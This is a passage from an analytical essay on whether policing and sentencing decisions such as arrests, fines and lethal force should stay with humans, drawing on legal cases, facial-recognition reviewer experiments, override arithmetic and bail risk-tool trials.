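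Green doubts human review partly because it gives people such a hard job. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. This argument is convincing when the reviewer has the same information as the software, as the detective did with her two photographs, but less convincing when the reviewer can find out something new.

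An officer in the street can ask the man his name, so she doesn't have to be better than the software at comparing faces. Officers dealt with the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts without arresting anyone. Shaun Thompson's half-hour stop shows that some officers ignore what they learn, but in his case the available information pointed to the right answer. The compromise therefore works best when the officer makes the important decision after an enquiry and before any arrest.

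This also weakens the comparison with *Loomis*. A police alert can be useful without justifying an arrest, because it can lead officers to evidence they would not otherwise have looked for. It changes whom they speak to, and what they learn should determine what they do next. A sentencing score usually goes straight to the judge as one more reason for a longer or shorter sentence, without starting such an enquiry, so Green's criticism is much stronger in sentencing.

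Green accepts that better design could improve human review, although training alone can't eliminate automation bias. One promising method is to make people record a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion. For example, an investigator could note the distinctive features of the face in the shop's footage before opening the list of possible matches. Another is to build tools that supply information without recommending a decision.

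Human review also doesn't have to be the only safeguard. Article 14 of the AI Act aims human oversight especially at risks that remain after the other requirements for high-risk systems have been applied. Once those requirements apply, a force will not be able to excuse an unsuitable system by having an officer review its output. This is close to Green's own proposal, which keeps human reviewers where tests show they help.

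Holding the officer responsible doesn't have to excuse anyone else. If the law removed her responsibility, she would have less reason to doubt a match before making an arrest. She can answer for the care she takes over each decision, while the chief answers for the choice of software, the threshold and the training, and the supplier answers for the design. The logs that the AI Act requires could help to separate these failures. If they showed that a detective had to review 200 matches in a shift, whoever set her workload should also answer for the mistakes.

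## Whether some decisions must stay human even if the machine is more accurate

Most people who want an officer to make the final decision expect her to catch the software's mistakes. This reason for giving her the final decision weakens as the software improves, and it would disappear if the software made fewer mistakes than she did even after she had spoken to the suspect. Some people would still want her to decide because they believe some decisions are reserved, meaning that a person must make them however accurate the machine is.

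The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes three demands: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a legal ban on using machines in certain decisions. Canada, China, the United States, the European Union and the African Union have all endorsed some version of the idea. Only the ban reserves a decision for people whether or not the person affected asks.

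Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no decision comes from a machine alone. People choose the training data, the design and the outcome that the software predicts, so almost any system would satisfy a rule that required some human involvement. Huq concludes that the dispute is about when people are involved. A right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires a person to use judgement after the software has classified a particular individual.

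### What "more accurate" has to mean

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the machine's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is recorded data such as age and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant facts that the judge can see but the data leave out, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. The judge has more information, but she may weigh it badly, and the noise may outweigh the benefit of the extra facts.

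A single accuracy figure can't settle whether a person or a program makes better predictions. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend is useless, even though it is right more than 95% of the time.

The assumption therefore has to be stronger. Suppose the software wrongly suspects fewer people than officers do and misses fewer offenders, and that both are true for men and women and for every ethnic group. This is generous, since the software behind Britain's national database failed the last condition in 2024, and Huq notes that bail tools can't equalise every measure of false positives between groups at once. If the case for reserving decisions for humans survives even this assumption, it doesn't depend on today's software being poor.

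### The bail study

The best-known evidence that software could outperform officials comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to return to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The study used "crime" as shorthand for this outcome.

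Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers estimated this from released defendants with similar records, and checked their estimates using the differences between lenient and strict judges. They calculated that the algorithm could have cut "crime" by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in "crime".

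These estimates come from a simulation. A judge who released a mother of three may have been thinking about her children, a factor the algorithm's score did not include. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms are difficult and give mixed results, and that risk tools have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The tools in use are also mostly simpler than the one in the study. Adensamer and Klausner cite a review in which six pretrial tools had an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is roughly the chance that the tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to offend or miss court than to someone who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. They also cite a study in which the COMPAS reoffending score did no better than people with little or no criminal justice expertise.

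The study is too old and too hypothetical to show that software should decide who goes to jail. But if even half of the estimated reduction was achievable, New York jailed many thousands of people who would have been released under a better ranking. People who want a human judge even when software is more accurate need to be able to justify that to those who were jailed.

### The case for a better decision instead

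Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would include due process, privacy and equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, says his article remains the most significant systematic treatment of the question.

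Huq considers a case that seems to support human review for everyone. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and cost her federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq still questions whether everyone the software turns down should be able to appeal to a person. Some of them would deserve their refusals, and the reviewer would have no easy way to tell who was being honest. Whether people appealed might also depend more on their wealth and education than on their innocence. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers raised those grades, the appeals would add errors.

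Huq would put the effort into audits and better data, which would also help the next person in Taylor's position. He uses Flint, Michigan, as an example of how preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. It went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer.

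The same reasoning applies to arrests. Suppose a force makes 10,000 arrests a year, of which 500 would be wrongful if officers decided and 200 if software did. Reserving the decision for officers would then mean 300 more wrongful arrests a year. It would be hard to justify this to those 300 people on the grounds that a human should make the decision.

The right Huq proposes instead would often be hard to enforce. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, but his meaning surely includes theirs. A score is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% go on to offend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies of risk tools report calibration, so people would often lack the evidence they needed.

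Huq also makes an exception. He would not use machines where there is no good measurable outcome to predict, or where a decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". Whether a frightened man with a knife leaves officers no choice but to shoot is surely such a judgement. Huq's disagreement with people who would reserve some decisions for humans is therefore narrower than it seems, and is about which police decisions the exception covers.

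### The officer's own suspicion

English law already reserves the decision to arrest someone without a warrant for a human. The constable making the arrest must personally suspect that person and have reasonable grounds for the suspicion. The leading case is the House of Lords' *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996).

Police in Londonderry arrested Gerard O'Hara in December 1985 over a murder and later released him without charge. At a briefing that morning, a superior had told the arresting detective that O'Hara was involved and ordered the arrest. O'Hara sued and lost, because the trial judge could infer that the briefing had included enough detail to justify the arrest. But the law lords held that the order alone would not have justified it, because an arrest is unlawful if only a colleague of the arresting officer knows the good grounds for it.

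The Court of Appeal's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008) applied this rule to an arrest made ten days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Police had held Raissi, whose brother was also a suspect, for four and a half days. The judges said an officer could not rely on the belief that his superiors probably had better information than they had shared. The trial judge had warned that allowing this would be only a short step from letting officers justify arrests by "obeying orders".

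A supporter of reserved decisions can argue that software is in the same position as the superior officer. Software cannot suspect anyone, and an officer who arrests a man because of an instruction on a screen has no suspicion of her own.

However, the standard for suspicion is low. The Irish Times' *Arresting officer must have formed genuine suspicion in his own mind*, a law report on O'Hara, records that an officer may rely on second-hand or anonymous information, even if it turns out to be wrong. Four informants had independently named O'Hara, and the European Court of Human Rights' *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001) accepted that the suspicion behind his arrest was reasonable. A face match can work like an informant's tip. If an officer knows how often the system is right and how clear the image was, she may well have reasonable grounds to believe it has identified the right man.

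The rule therefore requires the officer to hold a belief for reasons that a court can examine, whether or not she judges better than the machine. O'Hara is a good reason why police can't leave arrests to software today, but Parliament could change the rule. A 1978 law for Northern Ireland let constables arrest anyone they suspected of being a terrorist, without requiring reasonable grounds, and Lord Steyn thought there was a strong argument for letting officers rely on what their colleagues knew. Even if Parliament changed the rule, the requirement that every arrest have grounds that someone can state and defend would be worth keeping.

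### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accept that machines may come to outperform people, but they defend human judgement on grounds of equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. Software can never be arrested or jailed, so its judgements lack this reciprocity.

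This explains why many people would dislike a machine jury even if it never convicted an innocent person. It applies less well to police work, because an officer who lives in a quiet suburb could in theory be arrested but has little reason to expect that cameras will pick her out on her way to work. If reciprocity is supposed to make officers careful, it will have the least effect on how they treat the people they find hardest to identify with.

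People who set the rules can also be subject to them. A chief constable who approves a match threshold could walk past the cameras like everyone else, and a council could refuse to exempt its own members from a watchlist. This would give some reciprocity without an officer deciding each case. Reciprocity is a good argument for keeping juries human, but only a modest one for reserving street stops or arrests for human decision.

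### Facts that no rule foresaw

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgement on the ground of individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits. An algorithm applies what it learned from earlier cases to a new one. If the new case has an important feature that the earlier ones lacked, the algorithm cannot account for it. Green accepts this argument where decisions need ethical and contextual judgement, but he doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

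Suppose a woman missed a court date because her father had collapsed that morning. A system trained on thousands of missed court dates might correctly predict that people like her tend to miss the next one too. But an officer who heard her explanation could see that it changed what would be fair.

Huq gives two replies. First, the law often excludes unexpected facts on purpose. If the speed limit is 50 miles an hour, a court needs to know the driver's speed and little else, whereas a law requiring people to "drive reasonably" would invite all kinds of excuses. Second, a fact that matters once will probably matter again, so designers should add it to the data. Both replies work for routine decisions, but the second is weaker for rare events, because designers cannot add a feature that nobody has thought of yet.

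Huq also considers the objection that software judges people by statistics about others like them. He points out that people do this too, and that governments require everyone to use seat belts and get vaccines because of evidence about populations. But he sees a problem when officials use such evidence to decide what someone has already done. His example is a screensaver that is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had not been blue.

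A risk score is like the owner's guess. A young man with two old convictions for burglary would have the same score this morning whether or not he broke into a house last night. If police arrested people on such scores, obeying the law would not protect him from arrest, so he would have less reason to obey it. Huq plays this down because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, and because deterrence is the state's concern rather than the suspect's. But detectives spend much of their time investigating past crimes, and an innocent man has a strong interest in being able to avoid arrest by obeying the law.

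This argument implies that police should not arrest anyone on population statistics alone, whether a person or a machine does the calculation. A face match depends partly on who was in front of the camera, so it is closer to what the friend saw. An officer who arrests the burglar because "it's usually him" is guessing, like the owner of the laptop.

### Someone to answer for it

When the police arrest an innocent man, he may want someone to explain why, apologise and perhaps lose their job. Software can't do any of these things in a way that would mean much to him.

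Huq replies that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that the designers of an automated system do supply reasons when they choose its aims and data. That is true, but the designers can explain only why the system flags people of a certain kind, and both the man in the cell and a court will want to know why it flagged him in particular.

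An organisation can answer it, though. O'Hara brought his claim against the chief constable, not the detective who arrested him. Parliament could make forces pay for every wrongful arrest that software caused, even if no one had been careless, and require them to disclose how the system reached its result. The innocent man might do better under that law than under the present one, where he can lose because the officer's mistaken suspicion was reasonable. Adensamer and Klausner likewise want the debate to focus more on the responsibility of organisations.

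Their article also gives a better reason to worry about handing decisions to one system. They call the prejudice of a single official "retail bias" and that of an algorithm "wholesale bias". In their example, a caseworker with an odd prejudice about eyebrows handles 12 cases a day and so affects about 3,000 people a year. If software with the same prejudice guides 300 caseworkers, it affects up to 900,000, and nobody can avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

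Even if the software makes fewer mistakes in total than officers do, the same innocent people might suffer them repeatedly. A man who resembles a wanted robber would set off an alert at every station that used the system, whereas 50 different officers would not all have made the same mistake about him. But one correction could clear him at every station, which is easier than retraining 50 officers. A force therefore needs a quick way to record that a match was false and stop it from recurring, and it can do that without reserving every decision for a person.

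### Officers who choose not to enforce

The police don't enforce every law against everyone. An officer may let a teenager off with a warning for a small amount of cannabis, and under O'Hara a constable with good grounds for an arrest may still decide not to make one. Legislatures write broad offences partly because they expect this leniency. A perfectly accurate machine that reported every offence would make the law much harsher than legislatures intended.

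People don't receive this leniency equally, however. Huq reports that differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in 2005 by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Some studies found that racial disparities increased as well. Huq also argues that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

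Programmers can build some leniency into a machine. British police guidance on speeding has long advised forces to allow every driver a margin above the limit before they prosecute. A legislature could similarly require a system to ignore minor first offences. This would be fairer than leaving leniency to officers' moods, although it would miss cases where only someone at the scene could see that a warning was enough.

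Human decisions also slow the police down, which can be useful. If an officer needs ten minutes for each stop, the number of officers limits the number of stops. Automation saves most of that time, so a government may then use a power far more often than the public expected when approving it. Huq accepts this argument in principle and gives the example of lethal drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in their use. But he thinks more direct limits would usually work better. A law could cap the number of stops or deployments, but somebody would have to enforce the cap, whereas a shortage of officers limits them without any enforcement.

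One reason to keep some decisions human is that officers can refuse orders. A government that wanted to round up the people who had attended a protest would need the cooperation of hundreds of officers, and some of them might object or warn the people on the list. A machine would carry out the order, and a more accurate one would carry it out better. Police have obeyed orders like this many times, so nobody should rely on refusal as the main safeguard. But it is one of the few reasons for human decisions that become stronger as software improves, and it applies most to arrests and the use of force.

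### Killing and dignity

Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings until 2016, argued that year in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* that police should not let machines decide to use force against people. Police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and must judge in each case whether there is another way. Heyns thought that a machine cannot appreciate what it means to take a life, and that a person it kills has become a target in a calculation, with no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

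"Dignity" is an ambiguous word. Huq cites a survey that found the US Supreme Court using it in five senses. He also points out that people can be crueller than machines. A defendant in a busy court might prefer an impersonal system to a few minutes with a stranger who dislikes him and discusses his failings in public. A driver who has often had unpleasant roadside encounters with the police might likewise prefer a speed camera.

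Human decisions can violate dignity too. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. A minister would have given the order, but the court objected that the state would be treating the people on board as objects. Careful thought by the minister beforehand would not have changed how they were treated.

Another objection to Heyns's argument is that human error kills people too. If a machine shot fewer innocent people than officers did, the relatives of someone an officer had shot by mistake might not care that the officer had appreciated the value of life. This objection would be very hard to answer if anyone could show that the machine made fewer of these mistakes, but it is doubtful that anyone could show this for lethal force.

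Police killings are rare enough that a force would wait many years for adequate data. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent uses, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly kills in fewer than 1% of cases, a force would need about 300 uses without an error. Simulator tests could supply more cases, but actors don't behave like people who believe they are about to die. Many cases would also have no agreed right answer, because nobody can know whether a man with a gun would have surrendered after another five minutes of talking.

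Dignity alone therefore seems too vague to justify accepting more deaths. But dignity and the impossibility of a proper test together make a convincing case for leaving the decision to kill to humans.

### Three cases

A camera in an English town photographs a car doing 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The offence doesn't depend on the driver's intent, and a well-maintained camera measures speed better than an officer at the roadside could. The registered keeper gets a letter and must say who was driving. The driver can then accept a fixed penalty, normally £100 and three points on the licence, or ask for a court hearing.

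Hardly any of the arguments for reserving a decision for humans apply here. There is little for a person to judge, the state can refund a fine, and the driver can object before paying, so a right to contest is enough. People also become involved as the consequences get worse. A driver who collects 12 points within three years normally faces a driving ban, but can first ask a court to consider whether the ban would cause exceptional hardship.

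Suppose software is better than any detective at comparing faces, and it matches a man to footage from the scene of a robbery. Its accuracy at comparing faces doesn't settle whether police should arrest him. Even if the match is correct, he might have been a customer who left before the robbery began. An officer in England also needs reasonable grounds to believe that an arrest is necessary, and she may not have them if he would come to the station voluntarily.

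A police force could rely on the software to determine whether two faces match, without having detectives second-guess the more accurate system. But an officer should still decide whether to arrest the suspect, because the officer can listen to his explanation before detaining him. An appeal the next day can get him released, but by then he has spent a night in custody and his neighbours have seen him arrested.

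A future system might question him as well, check his alibi and make fewer mistakes than officers over the whole enquiry. The argument from unforeseen facts would then be much weaker. The remaining reasons to leave the decision to an officer would be that she can refuse an improper order and that a court can ask her what she believed and why. These are real advantages, but they might not be enough if the software prevented 300 wrongful arrests a year. A reasonable compromise would be to require both an officer's suspicion and the system's agreement before an arrest. Innocent people whom the system cleared would then not be arrested, although some guilty people would stay free for longer.

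On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill. California law requires elected bodies to approve military equipment, so the city's police had to submit a policy. It allowed officers to use a robot for deadly force only if lives were in imminent danger, other options were inadequate and a very senior officer authorised it. The police said they might fit a robot with explosives, as the Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision and sent the question back to a committee.

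San Francisco's robots were remote-controlled, so a person would have made every decision. Heyns's objection to killing by machine therefore did not apply, and even the strictest rule about human control would have allowed the policy. Many residents objected anyway. Their objection makes more sense as a worry that killing may become easier to order when it is done from a distance and puts no officer at risk.

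Supporters could answer that a robot might save lives, because an officer behind a door may shoot out of fear, while one at a control panel can wait. But the officer's safety also weakens the case for arming the robot. If no officer is in danger, the police can often keep talking, and the robot could carry a phone or a camera instead of a bomb. The case for an armed robot is strongest when a gunman is about to kill someone else and nobody can reach him safely. A ban could lead to a death in that situation, and the board members who supported the policy had reason to worry about it.

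### Which features matter

| Feature | Speeding fine | Arrest on a face match | Robot that decides to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low | High | Extreme |
| Can the state undo it? | Yes, with a refund | Only partly | No |
| Can the person object first? | Yes | Only if an officer listens | Hardly ever |
| Does someone have to judge intent or necessity? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone measure the machine's accuracy? | Easily | For the match, yes; for guilt, with difficulty | Almost certainly not |

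The more serious a decision is, the stronger the reason to give it to whichever makes fewer mistakes, the officer or the machine, though people often treat seriousness only as a reason to leave the decision to a person. A wrongful arrest does far more harm than a wrongful fine, so avoiding mistakes matters more when deciding whether to arrest someone. The same is true when the harm cannot be undone, because an officer's mistake is just as permanent as a machine's.

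The chance to object matters more. If a driver can put her case to a person before she pays, software can safely issue the fine without anyone checking every photograph. If the harm comes before any hearing, someone has to listen to the objection at the time. For now that has to be an officer, partly because of the limits of today's software.

The need to judge intent matters for a different reason. A machine might become good at guessing whether a man reaching into his coat wants a gun or a phone, and an investigator could check afterwards which it was. But whether the risk justified shooting him depends on how much danger the police should accept to spare his life. No test data contain that answer, so it makes no sense to call a machine more accurate. A legislature could write its own answer into the software in advance, but its members would be deciding about a man they couldn't see, and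 the rule would have to cover situations they had never imagined.

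## Whether human override makes decisions better: experiments and arithmetic

Researchers can test whether people catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer who can reject recommendations will reject some correct ones as well as some wrong ones, so her review can make decisions worse.

### The override formula

Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer reverses a share *w* of its right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones. After her review, the share of right answers is

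*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first term is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers she corrects. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

Take a reviewer who reverses 3% of right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones.

| System alone | Errors she corrects, per 1,000 answers | Errors she adds, per 1,000 answers | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
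| 80% right | 100 | 24 | 87.6% right |
| 90% right | 50 | 27 | 92.3% right |
| 95% right | 25 | 28.5 | 94.65% right |
| 99% right | 5 | 29.7 | 96.5% right |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. As the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reverse by mistake. Once the system is right more than about 94.3% of the time, she introduces more errors than she corrects. To improve a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

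A police force may not know which row applies to it. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* notes that most accuracy tests have used high-quality images or have not isolated the effects of particular defects, and that algorithms probably do worse on the poor images police often have. A system that is 99% right in a supplier's test might be 80% right on blurred footage from a shop, and the same reviewer would then be a great help.

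### When the reviewer can only say no

Someone who reviews face matches usually has less power than the formula assumes, because she can veto an alert but cannot correct a missed match. Her review can prevent wrongful stops, but it cannot reduce the number of wanted people who get away, and it increases that number if she vetoes a correct match.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts and 950 are right. The reviewer in the table would block 25 of the 50 wrong alerts and 28 or 29 of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, she has made things slightly worse. But most people think it is worse to arrest an innocent person than to miss a wanted one. If a wrongful arrest is *k* times as bad as a missed arrest, and *a* is now the share of alerts that are right, review is worthwhile when

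*k*(1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

In this example, *k* only has to exceed 1.14. Review can therefore be worth having even though it lowers overall accuracy.

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If *k* is 10, this reviewer is worth having only if fewer than about 99.4% of alerts are correct. The Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 were slightly more accurate than that. The reviewer would have blocked five of the ten false alerts and about 62 of the 2,067 correct ones, or about 12 correct alerts lost for each false one blocked.

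This is too pessimistic about live facial recognition, because the officer in the street can ask questions before anyone makes an arrest. It is more realistic for an operator who only compares two photographs. Psychologists can estimate *w* and *c* by experiment, but the value of *k* is a moral choice, of the kind that Friedman and Ponomarenko would leave to the public.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

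Automation bias, or trusting the software too much, lowers *c*. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *w* because people ignore a tool's advice, typically after seeing it make mistakes.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The standard example of omission is the airline pilot who relies on cockpit alarms instead of watching for trouble. A police officer would make the same mistake if she stopped watching the crowd because she assumed the camera would find anyone who mattered.

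Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer exists and people could in principle know it at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where nobody can yet be sure of the outcome. Checking a face match is a kind of diagnosis, and a reoffending score is a forecast. On this basis, officers would tend to trust face matches too much and risk scores too little.

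*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with AI recommendations. People should agree with good advice, so a better measure is how often they agree when the advice is wrong.

### Reviewing face matches

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this on 129 members of the American public in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds a pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

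Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with the system's help, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying all its answers. To score 78.9%, they must have rejected at least 14% of its right answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. Rejecting that many right answers would have made them less accurate than the system alone even if they had caught every error.

They were not good at catching mistakes either. When the system was wrong, final answers were between 31% and 45% less accurate than first answers, because some people abandoned their own correct answers. People who had only guessed switched to the system's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong.

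Participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for two seconds than for ten. Hua and colleagues did not find that people accepted significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so they could easily have missed an effect.

The faces disappeared before the system's answer came up, so participants couldn't look again, as a police operator normally can. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) instead showed Londoners each pair a second time along with the system's answer. The system made no errors on the test, and participants knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. None of them matched its perfect score, so everyone must have overruled a correct answer at least once.

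Mueller and colleagues also describe earlier research in which participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of all pairs showed different people, but nearly half of them when only a tenth did. False matches are much rarer than that in live facial recognition. If police operators react in the same way, *c* falls as the software improves, and the last rows of the table above overstate the reviewer's performance.

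The display also affects people's judgements. Participants who saw only the system's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. This is a reason to show operators the score, provided they understand it is not a probability.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who trusted an accurate system more gained more from it. Training that only warned operators about false matches might therefore make them too sceptical, so that they rejected more true matches.

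*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports an experiment in which volunteers saw pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different" and became more certain of whichever answer the label gave. The effect was the same whether they were told the label came from a person or a computer, although they said they trusted computers more. Where the law requires two people to verify a match, the second should therefore record an opinion before hearing the first person's.

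### Why better software leaves harder errors

An algorithm that makes few mistakes tends to confuse only people who look very much alike, and human reviewers confuse them too. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this on 801 untrained volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. For each of four commercial algorithms, they chose pairs of different people that the algorithm would wrongly match at a lax, medium or strict threshold. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs and three pairs of images of the same person. Nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, so automation bias could not affect their answers.

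Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a lax threshold would let through, and 21% of those that would pass a strict one. The paper says that detection "dropped by more than half", but its figures show a fall from about 91% to 79%; the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, yet reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one as from another, a difference that a police force would miss if it tested only the software.

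The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. The true pairs were unusually difficult, and three-quarters of all the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. Still, the value of a veto depends heavily on how many of the search's suggested matches are false. Reviewers who block 79% of false matches and 33% of true ones would block 395 false matches and lose 165 true ones if half of 1,000 suggested matches were false. If only five were false, they would block four and lose 328.

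A stricter threshold still protects innocent people far better, so these findings do not justify lowering it to make errors easier for reviewers to catch. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. If reviewers reject 91.5% of them, 85 remain. A threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 produces ten, and even if reviewers reject only 79%, about two remain. Most of the protection comes from the software's stricter setting, which cuts false matches from 1,000 to ten before anyone reviews them.

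Retrospective searches add another difficulty because they usually produce a list of candidates. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises research in which newer algorithms made the choice harder for examiners by filling the list with closer lookalikes. In another experiment, Australian government face examiners made more false identifications and found the right person less often when the list was longer. In the case of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested, Michigan State Police had a list of 243 images, and the examiner picked the ninth.

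The Italian police's facial recognition system always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, even if the right person isn't in it. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, had 180 non-experts use a copy of the system. When the right person was missing from the list, people who saw the faces in larger groups made fewer false identifications than people who saw them one or four at a time. Eyewitness research had led many police forces to expect the opposite, since witnesses who see suspects one at a time tend to make fewer false identifications. A force would therefore be wise to test its own screen layout instead of relying on research about identity parades.

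### Combining separate judgements

An override gives the reviewer the last word even if she is less accurate than the software. Another method is to average separate ratings from the person and the machine. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues tried this in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), using data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, who had judged 84 pairs of faces.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, on which a perfect judge would score 1 and the machine scored 0.947. Averaging a person's judgments with the machine's helped if the person's score was within about 0.092 of the machine's, so somebody who scored 0.855 could still improve the result. With people further behind, the average was usually worse than the machine alone. When the researchers combined the machine with each person in turn, about a quarter of the combinations scored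 below the machine alone.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm can still help it if she makes different mistakes, perhaps because she notices a scar that it ignores. But a police force that used this method would have to test its reviewers and leave out the least accurate. The algorithm in this experiment was based on a 2015 design, and fewer people would be close enough in accuracy to help a better one.

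Averaging can only determine whether two faces match. It could give an officer better information when she decides whether to make an arrest, but it can't replace her power to decide against one.

### Judges with risk scores

A city council deciding whether to buy a risk-score tool needs to know whether the software improves people's decisions. To decide whether to require a human check, it needs to know whether people improve the software's decisions, which experiments test less often.

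Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019). Participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm. They also made fewer false predictions of reoffending for both black and white defendants. For high-risk defendants, however, the effect of the advice differed by race. A council could therefore approve an algorithm that had passed a fairness test and still get unfair decisions from the people who used it.

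Evidence from real courts is similar. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where the gap in jailing between black and white defendants grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants.

The best test of such a tool is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed its first 1,891 cases. A judge decided whether arrested people could go home before trial, and on what terms. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge risk scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and eight facts from a person's criminal history. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the tool.

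| Result | Without scores (943 cases) | With scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise, with no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Later failed to appear in court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Imai and colleagues saw hints that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but no substantial change in racial disparities. They called the data preliminary because it covered only the first year of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the later analysis also found no significant effect on mistaken decisions.

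The judge followed about 70% of the tool's recommendations. Researchers who later compared the two found that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, so many of the overrides were probably right. Imai and colleagues also found the recommendations too severe unless missed court dates and new crimes are given heavy weight. The judge's decisions and the tool's recommendations may therefore reflect different values of *k*.

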